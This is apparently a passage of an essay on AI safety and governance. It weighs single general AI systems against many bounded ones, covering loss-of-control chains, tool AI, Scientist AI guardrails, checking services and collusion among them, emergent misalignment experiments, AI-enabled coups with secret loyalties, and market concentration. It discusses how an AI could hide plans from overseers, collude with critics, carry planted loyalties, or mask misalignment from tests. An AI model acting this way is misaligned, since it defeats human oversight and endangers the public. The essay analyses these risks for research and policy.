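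This is a good reply to anyone who thinks testing one copy is enough, but it doesn't show that the group is many systems. A network that has its own beliefs and goals and acts on them consistently is one agent, as a company can be. The network is therefore one system according to both the objection and the reply, because of its weights in the first case and its organisation in the second.

The word "collective" fits best when the network is more like a market than a company. Agents with different models and owners might together do everything that people can do, without the whole network having a common goal. Tomašev and colleagues allow for both kinds of network. They suggest that the law could hold a company-like group responsible for harm as a single entity, as it does with corporations. A market has no such entity, so someone would have to trace the harm back through a chain of agents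 and owners.

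## Is one general agent more dangerous than bounded systems?

Some researchers think a single general agent would be more dangerous because it could carry out a harmful plan without any help. A bounded system, which has limited skills, goals or freedom to act, would lack something the plan requires. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in detail. It argues that even without malice, an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown and gain resources, because both make the goal easier to achieve, and people might get in the way.

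### The chain of abilities

An AI would need several things at once to escape human control and do great damage. The goals and skills that Bengio and colleagues discuss fit into a chain of five links:

1. The AI has a goal that people didn't intend, and keeps it from one task to the next.
2. It can make and follow a long plan.
3. It can stop people from noticing the plan in time.
4. It has every skill the plan needs, such as persuasion and programming.
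5. It can act on the world, either directly or through people.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when careful developers reward the right one. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was usually at the end of the level, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the end. The agent had learned a goal that produced the right behavior during training but not after the coin was moved.

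If p₁ to p₅ are the chances of each link, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of the whole chain is:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If every link has a probability of 80%, the total probability is about 33%. If a designer cuts any one link to 5%, the total falls to about 2%. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones, but the formula shows why most proposals try to break one link rather than make every part of the system harmless. However, another AI or a person can supply the missing link.

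Breadth matters most for the fourth link. A program that predicts protein structures can do so far better than people and still have no ability to persuade or hack. A general model learns from many subjects and can combine them into skills that nobody trained it to have, which makes it both useful and dangerous.

The second link has become stronger since Bengio and colleagues wrote. In early 2025, people were still better than AI at software tasks that took more than a few hours. METR has since reported a time horizon of 27 hours, although its tasks are very different from a plan for escaping control.

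| Design | Links it removes or weakens | How they could return |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow agent | Skills | It works with agents that have other skills |
| Tool AI | Acting on the world | People follow its plans blindly, or automate the last step |
| Scientist AI | Lasting goals, and most ways of acting | A user builds a loop that acts on its answers |
| Task-focused services | Lasting goals and long plans, with separate checkers to expose deception | The services start to behave like an agent, or somebody builds an agent from them |

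An ordinary general agent doesn't reliably lack any of the five. But only the last design in the table needs many systems. Tool AI and Scientist AI could each be a single model with very broad knowledge. In this argument, the danger comes from combining broad skills, lasting goals and the freedom to act, and a single system need not have all three.

### Tool AI

In 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity that thought safety depended on giving a future AGI exactly the right goals. He thought even a careful attempt to do this would probably end in disaster, and proposed removing the last link instead, which he thought would be easier.

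Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps has no goal that would lead it to trick the driver into choosing a particular route. As Karnofsky described them, a tool and an agent both begin by using the available data to calculate which action would do best on some measure. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can write a tool instead of an agent.

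Karnofsky answered three objections:

- Some people expected AGI to come from an AI that rewrites itself, and thought that such an AI would have to be an agent. He replied that developers could improve a tool through a process that stops after a set number of rounds and produces another tool.
- A tool might have to act in order to collect data. He replied that it could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend what people should collect next.
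- Somebody might build an agent anyway to gain power. He agreed, but thought that a person that reckless wouldn't use the Singularity Institute's safety theories either, so the remedy was security against such people.

Readers' comments under the post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* raised a problem harder to answer. Driving directions are easy to check, but an AGI's most valuable advice would be big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them. People would then supply the fifth link themselves. Another reader, a system administrator, wrote that a program at work usually starts by answering a question, and once it does so reliably, the administrator lets it act with as little human input as possible.

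Gwern adds that an AI built only to answer questions might steer users towards easy ones, or influence the world so that its predictions come true. This worry applies only if the AI has acquired the goal of being accurate. Google Maps has no such goal, because programmers wrote its scoring rules. Such a goal is much harder to rule out in a large network that developers trained rather than wrote.

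Karnofsky was right that developers can separate advice from action. In today's products, the harness handles most of the "carry out the action" step, and a model without one can only produce an answer. But he also thought tools should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", and that hasn't held up. Companies now compete to sell agents, much as Gwern expected.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

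In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger is most acute when a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only two of the three can still be very useful. A self-driving car is autonomous and capable but narrow. A system that answers hard questions on any subject is general and capable but passive. A modest personal assistant is general and autonomous but not very capable.

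Aguirre, a physicist, wants legal liability to depend on the same three properties. Developers of systems with all three would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful, and in some cases executives would be personally liable under criminal law. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it has good enough guarantees of safety and control. He hopes companies would then choose not to build full AGI until they could make it trustworthy.

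As a backstop, governments would cap the computation used for any model, starting at 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second. Aguirre recognises that the cap could become less effective as AI needs less computation. In image recognition, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the same were true of the most advanced AI, a system that needs 100 times the cap today would fit under it in about five years.

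A more basic difficulty, according to a footnote in the essay, is that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to increase the others. In particular, it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A passive model could qualify for the lighter rules at release and become autonomous the next day, when a customer puts it in an agent harness. The law would have to cover what customers do with a model as well as what its developer sells.

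Aguirre also approves of composite systems, in which people oversee many components, none of them close to AGI. Only the whole would be general and highly capable. This fits well with Drexler's services, but its safety depends mostly on human oversight. If the overseers stopped paying attention, the composite would have all three properties, but a regulator who examined each component separately would not find one that did.

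### An AI that only estimates probabilities

Bengio and colleagues list a slightly different set of three ingredients for a dangerous agent: intelligence, goals, and affordances, which are the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent and have strong wishes but can't act on them. Removing any one ingredient should prevent most ways of losing control. Their "Scientist AI" is intelligent but has no goals and very few affordances.

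The system would have two parts. A world model generates explanations for the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit it well. An inference machine then averages over these explanations to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true.

The safety argument for the Scientist AI depends on it having little freedom to choose its answers. A chatbot can choose among many acceptable replies, so it could in principle pick the one that influences the user most. The Scientist AI instead gives probabilities, and each question has only one correct probability. A prediction can still change the outcome it predicts, as when a forecast affects an election, so Bengio and colleagues would ask the AI for the probability in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence.

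They also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AIs. Suppose an agent proposes an action, and its safety instructions have two equally plausible readings, one under which the action is harmless and one under which it has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. The Scientist AI averages the two and estimates a 5% chance of serious harm. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action, whereas a system that considered only the first reading would have allowed it.

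There are three main weaknesses:

- The guarantee is exact only with unlimited computing power. A real network would approximate the right probabilities, and in early 2025 researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields.
- A user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, doing it, and feeding back the results. Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of the Scientist AI to screen such requests, but they accept that this also needs laws and treaties.
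- A guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so developers of the safe system would have to keep up with developers of the unsafe one.

This proposal would make AI safer by removing its agency instead of narrowing its scope. Bengio and colleagues consider narrow agents safer than general ones, but they rate a system with no agency as the safest, however much it knows.

### Services that check one another

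Drexler would rather limit what each system is trying to do. Protecting itself or collecting money would not help a translation service do its job, because its task ends with the translation. Training for efficiency should even remove such behavior, since it wastes effort. He still expects useful software to survive and attract resources, but as a successful product does, without any part of the software planning to.

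Separate services also give developers more ways to check and control them. Developers can test a component on its own before it becomes part of a system that might have a reason to deceive them. They can limit the information each component receives and restart it from a saved state so that it carries nothing over from previous jobs. They can also have several services propose solutions while others look for faults.

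People who worry about superintelligence often reply that the proposers and critics would collude. Drexler thinks collusion is fragile, and lists the conditions that affect it:

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| It works even if some refuse | It fails if anyone refuses |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposing aims |
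| Repeated decisions that everyone can see | One-off decisions that are mostly hidden |
| Everyone knows how the others are placed | Nobody knows much about the others |

Developers can arrange most of what the right-hand column lists, and they often have practical reasons to. For example, different critics catch different mistakes, and a service that designs bridges doesn't need information about what the other services are doing.

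This is a good argument for the system Drexler described, but many of today's teams of agents are different. Anthropic's 1,000 Fermat agents, for example, were very similar and well informed about one another's work. Bengio and colleagues single out copies of one AI as a particularly important case of possible collusion, because copies are likely to have the same goals. A company that used ten copies of a model as proposers and critics would lose much of the diversity that Drexler's argument depends on.

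The scheme also assumes that somebody can tell when a critic is right. If one service finds a flaw in a drug design and another denies it, a person or a third service has to decide. One honest critic is enough to expose a bad design only if whoever decides can understand the objection.

Drexler doesn't claim that services would make AI safe. By his account, they would reduce the problem of controlling AGI agents but not solve it, and he lists five remaining risks:

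- People could use the services to build dangerous general agents.
- Bad actors could use them to do harm on purpose.
- Useful services could disrupt jobs, businesses, privacy and military security.
- Companies could sell seductive and addictive services that people welcome although they suffer from them.
- Connected services could start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build.

He finds it particularly hard to deal with people who deliberately build adaptable agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. Dividing AI into services does little to stop them and gives them better components.

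### Do faults spread inside one model?

Most of this is theory, but there is experimental evidence on the narrower question of whether a fault that a model learns on one task stays confined to that task.

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow area often makes it behave badly in others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original discovery, in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it in other models by training on wrong advice, by rewarding cheating at harmless tasks, and even by training on data in which every example looks innocent.

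In a typical experiment, researchers train a model on the narrow data, ask it unrelated questions, and have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence but below 30 for alignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives figures for Llama-3.3-70B, a model with downloadable weights, before and after training on risky financial data. The researchers then tried to repair the model with two methods of steering, which means adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty.

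| | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score | Score on an honesty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After the financial training | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Steered, first method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Steered, second method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Steering made the model more honest than it had been at the start, but at least half of the misaligned answers remained. So the training had done more than make the model dishonest.

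#### How reliable are the rates?

Rates from different experiments are hard to compare. Some researchers ask roughly fifty questions and others fewer than ten, and the result also depends on the scoring model and the cut-offs. A damaged model can also give confused answers that look misaligned.

Domingues and colleagues therefore built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded items on the subject of a model's training, so if a model trained on insecure code writes malware, that doesn't count as evidence that its bad behaviour has spread. They used eight models and 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers.

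The controls showed almost no misalignment, which is strong evidence that the bad answers in the training data cause the problem, rather than the subject or the extra training. But each combination had only one training run, so the results don't show how much depends on chance.

They also found that two models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in very different ways. Earlier work had suggested this too. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice recommended harmful things. Anyone deciding whether a model was safe for a particular job would miss this difference if they looked only at the overall rate.

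#### Why it happens

Researchers have proposed three kinds of explanation. The first is that the model has already learned to imitate many characters, including bad ones, and the narrow training strengthens a bad one. The second is that the model learns the intention the data implies, since someone who keeps supplying insecure code without a warning probably means harm. The third concerns the training process. According to Domingues and colleagues, nobody has been able to test these explanations against one another, because each relies on different models and data.

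Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but affects some questions much more than others. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted this activity in similar ways on the training questions and the unrelated ones. Both findings suggest that the fault spreads through representations the general model already had.

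#### What it means for specialists

Emergent misalignment seems to be a harmful form of transfer. If one model does ten jobs, bad training data for one job can damage its work on the other nine. If ten models with separate weights did those jobs, a fault in the coding model would not change the medical model.

However, the experiments also give reason to worry about specialists. The researchers trained a general model on one narrow job, which is how companies make many of their specialists. A "coding specialist" made this way can still discuss politics, persuade people and give medical advice, so only the requests it receives limit what it does. A small model trained from scratch on proteins can't develop this kind of broad fault, because it has no broad abilities for the fault to affect.

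At most, the results are evidence about the first link in the chain. Harmful answers to single questions don't show that a model has a lasting goal, let alone a plan. But they make it harder to trust a general agent just because it behaves well on the tasks it has been tested on.

### The case against many agents

Dividing the work can also create dangers that a single agent doesn't have. For example, a narrow agent that is good at persuasion and another that is good at programming could complete the chain together. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody would have to program them to collude. If two agents can each achieve their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense, cooperating is rational for both.

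Agents can also cause harm without bad goals. Suppose a sales agent misreads an order for 100 machines as 1,000. A purchasing agent buys parts for 1,000 machines, and a finance agent takes out a loan to pay for them. The purchasing and finance agents do their jobs correctly, but each makes the original mistake more expensive. A single agent might have made the same mistake, but it would have had the original order in memory when it applied for the loan.

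It is then unclear who should pay, especially if three companies own the three agents. Aguirre expects fault to be hard to trace when many parties contribute to a system that none of them fully understands. He proposes joint and several liability, under which the victim of a $3 million loss could recover the full amount from any responsible company, and the companies would have to divide the bill among themselves. This protects the victim, but a small supplier might be reluctant to contribute a component if it could end up paying for everyone's mistakes.

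Multiple agents are also harder to test than one, because any group of them might behave in a way its members don't behave alone. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. Someone testing a single agent has only one system and one record of actions to examine.

That advantage is real but smaller than it sounds, because a single large network is opaque and current tests can reveal deception but can't prove its absence. Domingues and colleagues describe attempts to cure emergent misalignment that only hid it, so the models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts. Drexler is probably right that a component with one narrow job is easier to test than a general agent, but his critics are also right that passing those tests is little evidence of how the components will interact.

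Bengio and colleagues doubt that having many AI systems would make the world safer by allowing good ones to stop a bad one. Some attacks are much easier to carry out than to defend against. If a hostile AI released a dangerous virus, friendly AIs might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still need months or years to test and manufacture it.

A general agent with lasting goals seems more dangerous than a collection of bounded systems when the risk is AI taking control away from people. The bounded systems would have to find one another, discover a common interest and keep every critic quiet, while the general agent could start alone. A loose network of bounded systems may well be worse for accidents and disputes about blame. A large team of copies of one general agent could have both problems, since each copy has the full range of skills and the copies could cooperate unusually easily.

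## Would one system for every task concentrate power?

Concentration can mean that one system has most of the abilities, that a few firms have most of the customers, or that a few people have most of the political or military power. People who worry about AGI and power often conflate these when they infer that one system able to do everything would put one person or company in charge of everyone.

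Performing every task, dominating a market and holding political power are different things, and none guarantees the others. A smartphone works as a camera, a map and an alarm clock, yet dozens of companies make smartphones. A company that sold 90% of the world's lifts would be rich, but it couldn't pass a law or order an arrest.

| Step | What also has to be true | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
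| From abilities to market share | Few firms can afford to build the system, and rivals can't copy it or catch up | Downloadable weights, cheap imitation, customers who switch |
| From market share to political power | Customers and governments can't do without the firm or overrule it | Regulation, rival suppliers |
| From abilities straight to military power | One group is far enough ahead for long enough, and is willing to use its lead | Rivals who catch up, nuclear weapons, insiders who refuse |

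A secret military project could have no customers at all and still become very powerful, so market share isn't a necessary stage.

### The price of entry

Suppose a general model that can work in 100 fields costs $10 billion to train, and a specialist model for one field costs $300 million. Specialists for all 100 fields would cost $30 billion, three times as much as the general model. The general model is cheaper than separate specialists if it covers at least 34 fields. But very few of the many companies that can raise $300 million for a specialist can raise $10 billion for a general model.

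The saving depends on how much it costs to adapt the general model to each field. At $50 million per field, the total is $15 billion, half the price of the specialists. At $200 million per field, the saving disappears. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the AI market, Korinek and Vipra (2024) think adaptation costs far less than the original training, and that businesses often already own the data they need. They therefore expect large economies of scope, meaning that one company can serve many fields much more cheaply than many companies can serve one each.

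High training costs also limit how many companies can survive. Suppose customers in all 100 fields yield a total of $40 billion in profit, before training costs, over the life of one generation of models. At most four companies can then recover the cost of a $10 billion training run. If training the next generation costs $30 billion and the total profit stays the same, only one can. If the profit also triples, up to four can again. Korinek and Vipra say rising training costs push the market towards natural monopoly, but they consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

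*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* first circulated as a draft in 2023, when GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. By the end of that year, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had 69% of the market for generative AI. Competition then increased unexpectedly, and a little over a year after the draft, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. In head-to-head comparisons, users preferred the top model's answer to the runner-up's only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding, and competition had pushed prices so low that they barely covered the cost of running the models.

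So an expensive general model can lead to a market with a few fierce competitors instead of a single winner. Korinek and Vipra don't find this entirely reassuring, because online platforms also competed fiercely for years, at a loss, before a few of them dominated. Some of the forces that helped those platforms are weaker in AI. For example, a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join, whereas a social network is useless without other users. Other forces, such as people's reluctance to switch, are about as strong.

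Korinek and Vipra also write that, unlike a platform, a lab with better models can use them to build its next model faster, which may widen its lead. If this effect were strong enough, one lab could leave the rest behind and, since AGI could do any cognitive work, dominate the whole economy.

### How far ahead would one project have to be?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A project could use this advantage to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. That body could be an AI, a dictatorship or a democratic world government, and the term applies regardless of how many AI systems there are.

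Bostrom argues that whether power becomes concentrated depends largely on how the leader's head start compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Rivals can catch up if that takes decades, but if it takes days, the leader may finish before anyone else has begun.

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a company with a three-month lead can handle software tasks roughly 1.8 times as long as its nearest rival can. If progress became ten times as fast and the rival still reached each level three months later, the leader could handle tasks about 320 times as long. But if the rival sped up too and its delay shrank to nine days, the ratio would return to about 1.8. Faster progress therefore widens the lead this way only if no one else has access to whatever speeds up the leader.

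Even a large lead doesn't automatically give its holder power. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union didn't until August 1949, but the United States did not take over the world in between. Perhaps it could have and chose not to, or perhaps it had too few bombs. Bostrom thinks an AI might be less restrained than a government, partly because a government has to persuade its own members to go along.

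Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more confident that a lead would be enough. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he grants that a country can fall behind in one or two military technologies, such as stealth aircraft, and make up for it elsewhere. He argues that superintelligence would be different because it would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers who could advance every technology at once. This is a good reason to expect a large advantage in research. However, the leader would still have to build what it designed, such as a better missile defence, and a rival with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them while the leader was still building factories.

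#### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one project could pull so far ahead. Hanson is the economist who later compared Drexler's AI services to firms, and Yudkowsky is one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they began on a blog in late 2008 and debated live in June 2011. "Foom" is their word for a very sudden increase in an AI's abilities.

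Yudkowsky thought a small team might build an AI that could improve its own design. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next one, so it could overtake the rest of the world before anyone else could react. Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do nearly all mental work better than people. But he doubted that one machine, built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could go from losing to a single person to beating everyone within a few weeks.

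Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that makes tools for making better tools and keeps them all for itself. The closest real example he could find was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and hoped that his team's software would make the team better at writing software. Engelbart's ideas spread through the computer industry, but his team never outpaced the rest of it. Hanson thought this was because useful knowledge is scattered among many people, so innovators usually gain more from trading with others than from working alone. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people using them, whereas a self-improving AI would change the system that does its thinking.

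So far, each of them looks right about something different. Yudkowsky expected general methods to work across many fields, and today's general models fit that better than separately developed tools would. Hanson expected no small project to break away from everyone else, and none has. Abilities have become concentrated in single systems, but no one project has gained power over the rest. In a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, one reader argues that Yudkowsky greatly overrated clever algorithms compared with greater resources.

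The dispute isn't over, because AI has only recently begun to do much of the research at the leading companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that if progress stays gradual, ordinary political and economic competition will mostly decide the outcome. A few big actors, such as the American and Chinese governments, would matter more than others, but nobody would control the whole process.

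### Taking power without many helpers

A small group might also use AI to take over one country, which doesn't require a lead over the whole world. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen. Even dictators have always needed many people to fight, keep records, collect taxes and make arrests. Those people can refuse, and coups often fail when enough of them do. AI that could do their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary.

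Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make such a coup easier:

- Leaders could staff the army and the civil service with AI that is loyal to them personally and not to the law.
- Somebody with access to the training process could give an AI a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to later models that it helps to build.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy.

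Using copies of one model for many posts increases the danger. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 copies of one model hold those posts, they will probably all decide the same way, so the chance is close to 90%. The real difference is smaller, because human officers watch one another before they decide. Uniformity can also protect people. If developers have reliably trained the model to refuse illegal orders, every copy will refuse them.

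The coup argument doesn't depend on having one system for every task. A minister with fifty specialised systems for drones, surveillance and payroll would have much the same advantage if her office controlled all fifty. A general model mostly makes it easier to replace a wide range of people quickly.

To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups and to publish the rules it follows. They also want outside experts to check models for secret loyalties, and they want several independent bodies to have access to the most powerful abilities. Sharing access is probably the most dependable of these measures because it works even if nobody can detect a secret loyalty.

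### The gaps between developers in late 2026

No company has kept a long lead on public rankings. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines scores from several tests into its Intelligence Index. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's best model was tenth on the index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) then placed Google's next model third. The three companies were within weeks of one another.

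Models with downloadable weights are only a few months behind closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the same index, measures how many months earlier a closed model reached each open model's score. The gap was nearly ten months at the end of 2024, but by mid-2026 it had narrowed to between two and three and a half months, as Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z AI began releasing models close behind the leaders. The research group Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities.

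The size of the gap depends on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This suggests that familiarity with the tests raised some open models' scores, so the usual estimates of three or four months may be too low.

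Established abilities also become cheap very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. The rate starts at about 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra when they are the first to reach a new level, but only until competitors arrive. If so, the leaders have market power, but it doesn't last long.

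However, the 13-fold figure is for the cost of *using* a model. It doesn't show that training a leading model has become cheaper, and the cost of training is what keeps new companies out. One of Roodman and Bye's readers asked how much of the fall comes from companies selling at a loss, which only companies with patient investors can do. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that cheap open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies' own models are getting cheaper too.

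These measurements are good evidence against lasting control of any *fixed* ability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, and a company can't base lasting power on an ability that everyone will have at home next year. But a lag of a few months matters more when the advantage comes from being first, as in finding a flaw in an enemy's computer systems before the enemy fixes it.

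#### What the rankings leave out

Public rankings can't measure models that nobody outside the company has used. The OpenAI model that solved the Navier-Stokes problem was one of these. The gaps between leading companies are still small if their unreleased models are all about equally far ahead of their public ones. But if one company's unreleased model is much further ahead, outsiders might not find out until the company chooses to tell them. An internal model also suits the feedback loop Korinek and Vipra describe, since it can speed up the company's research without helping any rival.

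The cost of competing in AI keeps rising. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's recent findings, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic can't pay for that out of its own income, and very few organisations could. According to the Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company will probably have to ask investors for patience during its first years on the stock market while it spends billions more than it earns.

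The gap between countries is wider than the gap between companies, at least in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two data centres can't show the whole gap between two countries, but the comparison makes it more surprising that Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Chinese developers seem to be getting close with much less computing power, which is evidence against the idea that whoever spends most will always lead.

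#### Who controls the company?

A few people can control each company even when the gaps between companies are small. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes this at Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustee seats, elects a majority of the board. Public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9% of the vote, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they generally won't be able to affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote".

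| Who | What they control at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of most board members |
| The seven co-founders together | 50.1% of most other votes, including those for the remaining directors |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of those votes |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | A share of the profits, but almost no votes through their special class of stock |

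This control is highly concentrated, but no one person has it. Unless most of the founders agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, and it disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Founders and trustees can also check each other to some extent. People who fear that investors would push a company to take dangerous risks may prefer this arrangement, but it also makes it harder to remove founders who take those risks themselves.

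Controlling a company is still far from controlling a country. Anthropic's founders have to obey laws, keep employees who could leave for a rival, and satisfy customers who could switch to a model ranked a place or two lower. Each constraint would weaken if the company's AI could replace its employees and no rival could match it.

Suppliers can also influence an AI company. One that can delay next year's chips may have more influence than a shareholder who can vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the chip company Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to help finance it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google, which sells a rival model, bought about $10 billion worth.

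### Would many systems spread power more widely?

If each AI system specialized in one field, a $300 million company could enter that field without competing in the other 99. But this would spread power more widely only if the specialists' owners didn't all depend on the same few suppliers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sorts relationships between AI companies into layers such as capital, hardware, infrastructure, data, research and models. Even with hundreds of companies in the models layer, one company could dominate the layer below.

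Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the results, which is called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

An economy of specialist companies can look competitive or monopolised, depending on which market we measure. If 100 specialists each have 1% of their market, its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared market shares) is 100 × 1² = 100, far below the 1,800 above which American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated. But if all the specialists' customers come through a single router, the index for the routing market is 100² = 10,000, the highest possible value.

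The router's owner could rank its own specialists first, charge the others a fee for every request, or cut one of them off. It could also track what customers ask for and build its own version of whatever sells best. The owner of a marketplace for agents, or whoever issued the agents' identities, would have similar options.

However, a high score doesn't prove that the owner has any of this power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper about chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on economists who warn against inferring market power from concentration alone, since a firm may have won its customers by being more efficient. The owner's power depends on how easily people can use another router. If specialists can list themselves elsewhere in an afternoon and customers can switch with one click, the owner can't abuse its position even if it has every customer. It can if its router holds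 years of customers' records in a format that nobody else can read.

Chipmakers are harder to avoid. Korinek and Vipra found that model developers were competing fiercely, but Nvidia had an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors and supplied all the leading developers they examined. Its position has since become less secure. Epoch AI estimates that Google shipped twice as much computing power in its own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. But specialist models also need chips, so switching to them wouldn't by itself weaken the chipmakers.

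Even when many models are available, people may use only a few. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts only four substantive providers of closed models and describes the open market as far more crowded. Yet it finds adoption of open models "brutally concentrated" in a few of them. Hanson expects most industries to keep many suppliers, and he may still be right about AI services in general, but power could concentrate in the layers those services share.

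Korinek and Vipra suggest several remedies that don't depend on whether AI is one system or many. Regulators could require common standards so that customers can switch providers easily. They could make the owner of an important model or platform serve every customer on similar terms, as electricity companies must, and stop it from favouring its own products. Governments could also encourage open models or require leading labs to share research, although both would spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones.

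A modular industry does give regulators one extra option. A court can order a company to sell its router and keep its specialist models, but it can't usefully cut a single network's weights in half. Weights are very cheap to copy, though, so a government that wanted to end one company's control of a general model could make the company license it to ten competitors, each of which would then have all the model's abilities.

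## What happens when the same system is deployed everywhere?

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of the people who could repay a loan. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten refuse such an applicant is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If they all use the same system, the chance is 5%.

If a million good applicants each apply to all ten lenders, the lenders make 500,000 wrong refusals whether they share a system or make independent mistakes. With independent mistakes, they refuse about 400,000 people at least once, but nearly all of those people can get a loan from another lender. With a shared system, all ten lenders refuse the same 50,000 people, who can't get a loan anywhere.

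Researchers call the use of the same system in many places monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows only one crop and can lose all of it to a single disease. One system that did every task would be an extreme case, because the same person might run into the same fault at a bank, at a hospital and in a job application. Monoculture can also occur without AGI, for example when ten lenders use different products that all run on one model.

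### When a better algorithm makes worse decisions

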